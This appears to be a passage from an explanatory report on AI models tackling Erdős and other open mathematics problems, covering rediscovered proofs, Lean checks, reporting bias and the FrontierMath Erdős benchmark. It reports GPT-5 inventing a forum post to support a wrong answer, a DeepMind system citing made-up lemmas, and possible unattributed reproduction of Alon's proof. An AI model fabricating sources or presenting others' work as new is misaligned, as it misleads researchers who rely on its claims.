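Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan used GPT-5 on a question about error-correcting codes. It gave a wrong answer and supported it with a claim that one of them had once asked the question on an internet forum and received that answer. Both parts of the claim were false. As in Gowers's case, the model invented a source to support an argument it had already made. Sawhney and Sellke may have had a better experience because they asked only for a search, so GPT-5 had no earlier argument to support. Two anecdotes can't establish this, but they are a reason to ask for the literature before asking for a proof.

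By March 2026, Tao was using AI for literature search, which he had already named as a promising use. At a conference that month, he said that AI in mathematics and theoretical physics now "saves more time than it wastes", according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026). Searches that used to take him hours or weeks could now produce a useful overview of the relevant papers in minutes, and his own papers had fuller references as a result. OpenAI has an obvious interest in publishing such praise, but Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American much the same. He thinks it is a mistake to call these models "just a search engine", because once or twice one had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

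## How a new solution is told from a forgotten one

A proof that seems new is a new solution only if it is correct and nobody has published the result before. The ten solutions from October 2025 were correct, but their results had already been published.

### Checking that a proof is correct

Experts can check a proof by reading it line by line, which is slow, or someone can write it in Lean and have a computer check every step. The computer check does not show whether the formal statement matches the question the mathematician had in mind. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe two such mismatches from a Google DeepMind project. Problem 125 and part of Problem 741 ask about the "density" of a set, the share of the whole numbers it takes up in the long run. That share may never settle on one value, so mathematicians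 distinguish its lowest and highest long-run values. The system first proved versions that assumed a single value. The team then specified the lowest value for Problem 125 and the highest for 741, and the system solved those versions too.

### What a failed search is worth

No program can certify that a theorem is missing from the literature. A single reference proves that a result is old, but a search that finds nothing only makes it more likely that the result is new. After the October episode, Bloom, Tao and others began reporting their failed searches on Bloom's site. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate".

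A search that finds no earlier solution doesn't prove that none exists. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 problems listed as open have a forgotten solution, and that a search finds eight of those ten. Two of the remaining 92 problems already have a solution, so the risk has fallen from 10% to about 2%. But nobody knows the real success rate of these searches, and the solutions they miss are likely to be the ones that are hard to find because they use unfamiliar vocabulary or appear in a passing remark. A second search with the same model may well miss them again.

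Other collections of open problems have the same trouble. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) dropped a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of problems in group theory, after a second review showed that the answer was already in the literature.

### Clique-avoiding codes: Alon's proof without Alon's name

Guruswami and Gopalan, the two researchers for whom GPT-5 invented a forum post, later got a correct proof from the model. Their question concerns n points and the lines between all pairs of them. A parity check selects some of these lines, and a set of lines passes the check if it contains an even number of the selected ones. A clique is the set of all lines within some group of two or more points. The researchers wanted to know how few checks ensure that no clique passes them all. Choosing checks at random shows that n are enough, and GPT-5 at first insisted that nearly n were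 necessary.

When the researchers challenged one of its faulty arguments, GPT-5 proved that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. The proof describes a group of points by n variables, each 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member. For each check, the number of selected lines inside the group is a quadratic polynomial in these variables, and the size of the group is a linear one. The Chevalley–Warning theorem implies that if the degrees of the polynomials add up to less than n, the number of groups that make all of them even is even. The empty group is one of these groups, so there must be another. With r checks the degrees add up to 2r + 1, so whenever that is less than n, some non-empty group with an even number of points gives a clique that passes every check.

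Guruswami and Gopalan found a matching construction themselves, which gave them the exact answer to a question they had wondered about for years. Soon afterward they learned that the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro afresh what was known about the question, it named Alon's paper.

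Bubeck and colleagues think GPT-5 reproduced Alon's proof without identifying the source. It might instead have rederived the proof, since Chevalley–Warning is a classical theorem. The false starts don't show which happened, because a model can make mistakes on the way to a proof it has seen in training. But they may have made the result look more like a discovery.

### Problem 333 and the Christmas retraction

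In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price were giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. According to Quanta Magazine, they had noticed that it made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they presented problems as easier than they were. Early on Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, a question about sums of sets of integers. He believed it was the first time a language model had autonomously solved an Erdős problem that no human had.

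A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature search. "As someone who has fallen for this twice now, it's quite gut-wrenching," he wrote. His claim was still closer to the truth than Weil's in October, because the model had produced a proof and Barreto had qualified the claim with "to the best of our knowledge".

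Checking a proof in Lean does not establish that the solution is new. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, including Problem 397, and Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, translated them into Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Problem 397 was a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone searching only research journals would have missed it.

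Tao's public wiki of AI contributions gives some idea of how often this happens. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarizes its entries up to the end of June 2026. In about 60 cases, AI worked without significant human involvement and nobody has identified comparable literature. In about 25 more, people found comparable literature only afterward. So people later found precursors for about three in ten of the results that had none known at first. "Comparable" need not mean identical. The share may rise, because some of the 60 could have precursors that nobody has found yet.

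### Problem 848: one idea from GPT-5 Pro

Sawhney and Sellke also worked on a problem that was still open. Problem 848 asks for the largest set of whole numbers up to N such that for any a and b in the set, equal or different, ab + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is divisible by 25. They make up 4% of all whole numbers. Erdős asked whether this set is the largest possible when N is large.

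Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and regularly posts on Bloom's site, had already noted that the case a = b limits the set to about 10.5% of the numbers. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a prompt based on a comment by another user, Stijn Cambie, who suspected that a more careful count would give a lower figure. After 21 minutes the model proposed using a single unexpected member of the set to restrict all the others.

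Suppose the set contains a number b whose remainder on division by 25 is neither 7 nor 18, the two remainders for which a² + 1 is divisible by 25. Then for every a in the set with remainder 7 or 18, 25 cannot divide ab + 1, so the square of some other prime must divide it. Most numbers a with those remainders don't meet this condition, which limits the set to about 5.5% of the numbers. If b is also even, then ab + 1 is odd, so 4 cannot divide it, and the limit drops to about 3.8%. Since this is below 4%, a largest possible set contains no such even number.

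GPT-5 Pro tried to finish the proof but made many errors. The mathematicians completed it by working through the remaining cases, and they describe the model's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics".

### Problem 728: a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro

By January 4, 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro to Problem 728, a question about divisibility. This time nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto used Aristotle to verify the argument, and Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, had ChatGPT write it up. This was the solution Tao described as more or less autonomous.

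People contributed mostly by choosing the problem, prompting the model and arranging the checks. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. He gives each one to a fresh copy of the chatbot for criticism and repeats this until the solution looks workable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* classes Problem 728 as open but minor, and says it was solved with known methods. The argument that the solution is new relies on searches that found no earlier one, and such searches are weaker evidence for an obscure problem than for a famous one.

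### The unit distance conjecture

The well-known unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that a grid-like arrangement is close to the best possible, with the number of pairs growing barely faster than n. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory that no one had successfully applied to the problem before.

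OpenAI says it ran a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems without targeting this one, and it calls the solution autonomous. Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the solution the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself".

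Mathematicians had studied the conjecture for 80 years and generally believed it, so they would almost certainly have noticed a published counterexample. That is much better evidence of novelty than any failed search for an earlier solution to Problem 728.

The announcement was also very different from the October posts, which gave problem numbers and an increasingly inaccurate description that Bloom corrected afterward. In May OpenAI showed the result to mathematicians before announcing it. It published the proof alongside a paper in which nine outside mathematicians verified, shortened and commented on it, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. AIChief, summarizing a TechCrunch story, still quoted Weil's deleted October post.

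The original proof is 18 pages long. A later Lean version is 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof uses, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains.

### Google DeepMind's two counts

Individual successes don't show how often a model fails. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind published the results of running Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model, on 700 problems listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated screening left 212 candidate answers, which human reviewers narrowed to 27 and then to 13.

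Four of the 13 solutions appear to be new, and the other nine had already been published. The abstract of the February 5 revision gives five and eight, but the team had just reclassified Problem 935 as a rediscovery. Quanta Magazine reports four and nine, which matches the solutions that Feng and colleagues present as new: Problems 652 and 1051, and parts of 654 and 1040.

Problem 654 shows how modest these could be. Given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, Erdős asked whether one of them must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia placed the points on two perpendicular axes, in mirror-image pairs. The two points in a pair are equally far from any point on the other axis, so no point has more than about three quarters of n different distances. Erdős himself had called the question "perhaps too optimistic". He had also posed a version with no three points on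 a line, which Aletheia answered incorrectly.

For Problem 652, Aletheia cited a 1992 theorem that the team could not find. The team repaired the proof with a similar theorem from 1998 that had different exponents. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty", and they warn of "subconscious plagiarism" by AI. *From Solvers to Research* points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs. The 13 include both new solutions and ones found in the literature, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were really open.

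In May Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that another DeepMind system had solved "9 of 353 open Erdős problems" at a few hundred dollars each. The 353 were statements in Lean, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom find that the nine cover seven problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four (26, 125, 152 and 846). Bloom's site also marks Problem 741 as solved, but whether it is depends on how "density" is read. The system settled only two of the three parts of Problem 12 and a variant of Problem 138, so both problems remain open.

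Lean did keep out false claims. In several failed attempts, the system relied on lemmas it described as established in the literature, but the team looked for them and found that they were made up.

### Tao's four shortcomings

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the basis of the essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao identified four shortcomings in the evidence from announced AI successes. Adamczewski and Bloom summarize them:

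- **Reporting bias.** Companies and individuals announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate.
- **Costs.** They often leave out how many attempts they made and how much computing they used.
- **Human scaffolding.** Mathematicians may have steered the model through prompts that nobody else has seen.
- **Contamination.** Part or all of the solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

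OpenAI's next major release illustrates the first two. On August 1, 2026, it announced ten results from an internal version of its model Astra, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens, the units of text that model users pay for, at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to be the cost per problem and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "And yes we did try other major problems without success."

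### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI, a research group, built FrontierMath Erdős with Bloom to measure success under fixed conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth shortcoming to the four Tao listed, which is that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. Bloom had criticized the use of his list of Erdős problems as a benchmark, partly because the problems vary so much. For this test he chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them.

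Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It works without human help or internet access, though it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checks that the model hasn't altered the statement.

At the launch on September 1, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor 5.1, solved none. The run cost about $20,000 per model, so Astra's solutions cost roughly $10,000 each. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, which raised the total number of solved conjectures to five but don't count toward the score.

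| Problem | Conjecture | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A graph can need infinitely many colors even if deleting very few lines makes any finite piece two-colorable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
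| 126 | The sums of pairs from n whole numbers involve a number of different primes that grows faster than log n | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A graph with enough lines contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth exponent for the most lines a graph can have while avoiding some bipartite graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

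The six disproofs of Problem 74 appear to use three distinct arguments, which would be surprising if the model were reproducing a single source.

The fixed conditions address every shortcoming on the list except contamination. To avoid contamination, Adamczewski and Bloom rely on the problems being open, which works only if nobody has overlooked an existing solution. That risk is small for problems that many specialists have studied. A bigger difficulty is that later models can be trained on solutions published from now on. By October 29, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of these solutions were in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. The latest published knowledge cutoff of any model tested by then was June 2026, before any of the solutions existed. For newer models, Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved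 before their cutoff and compare all models on the rest.
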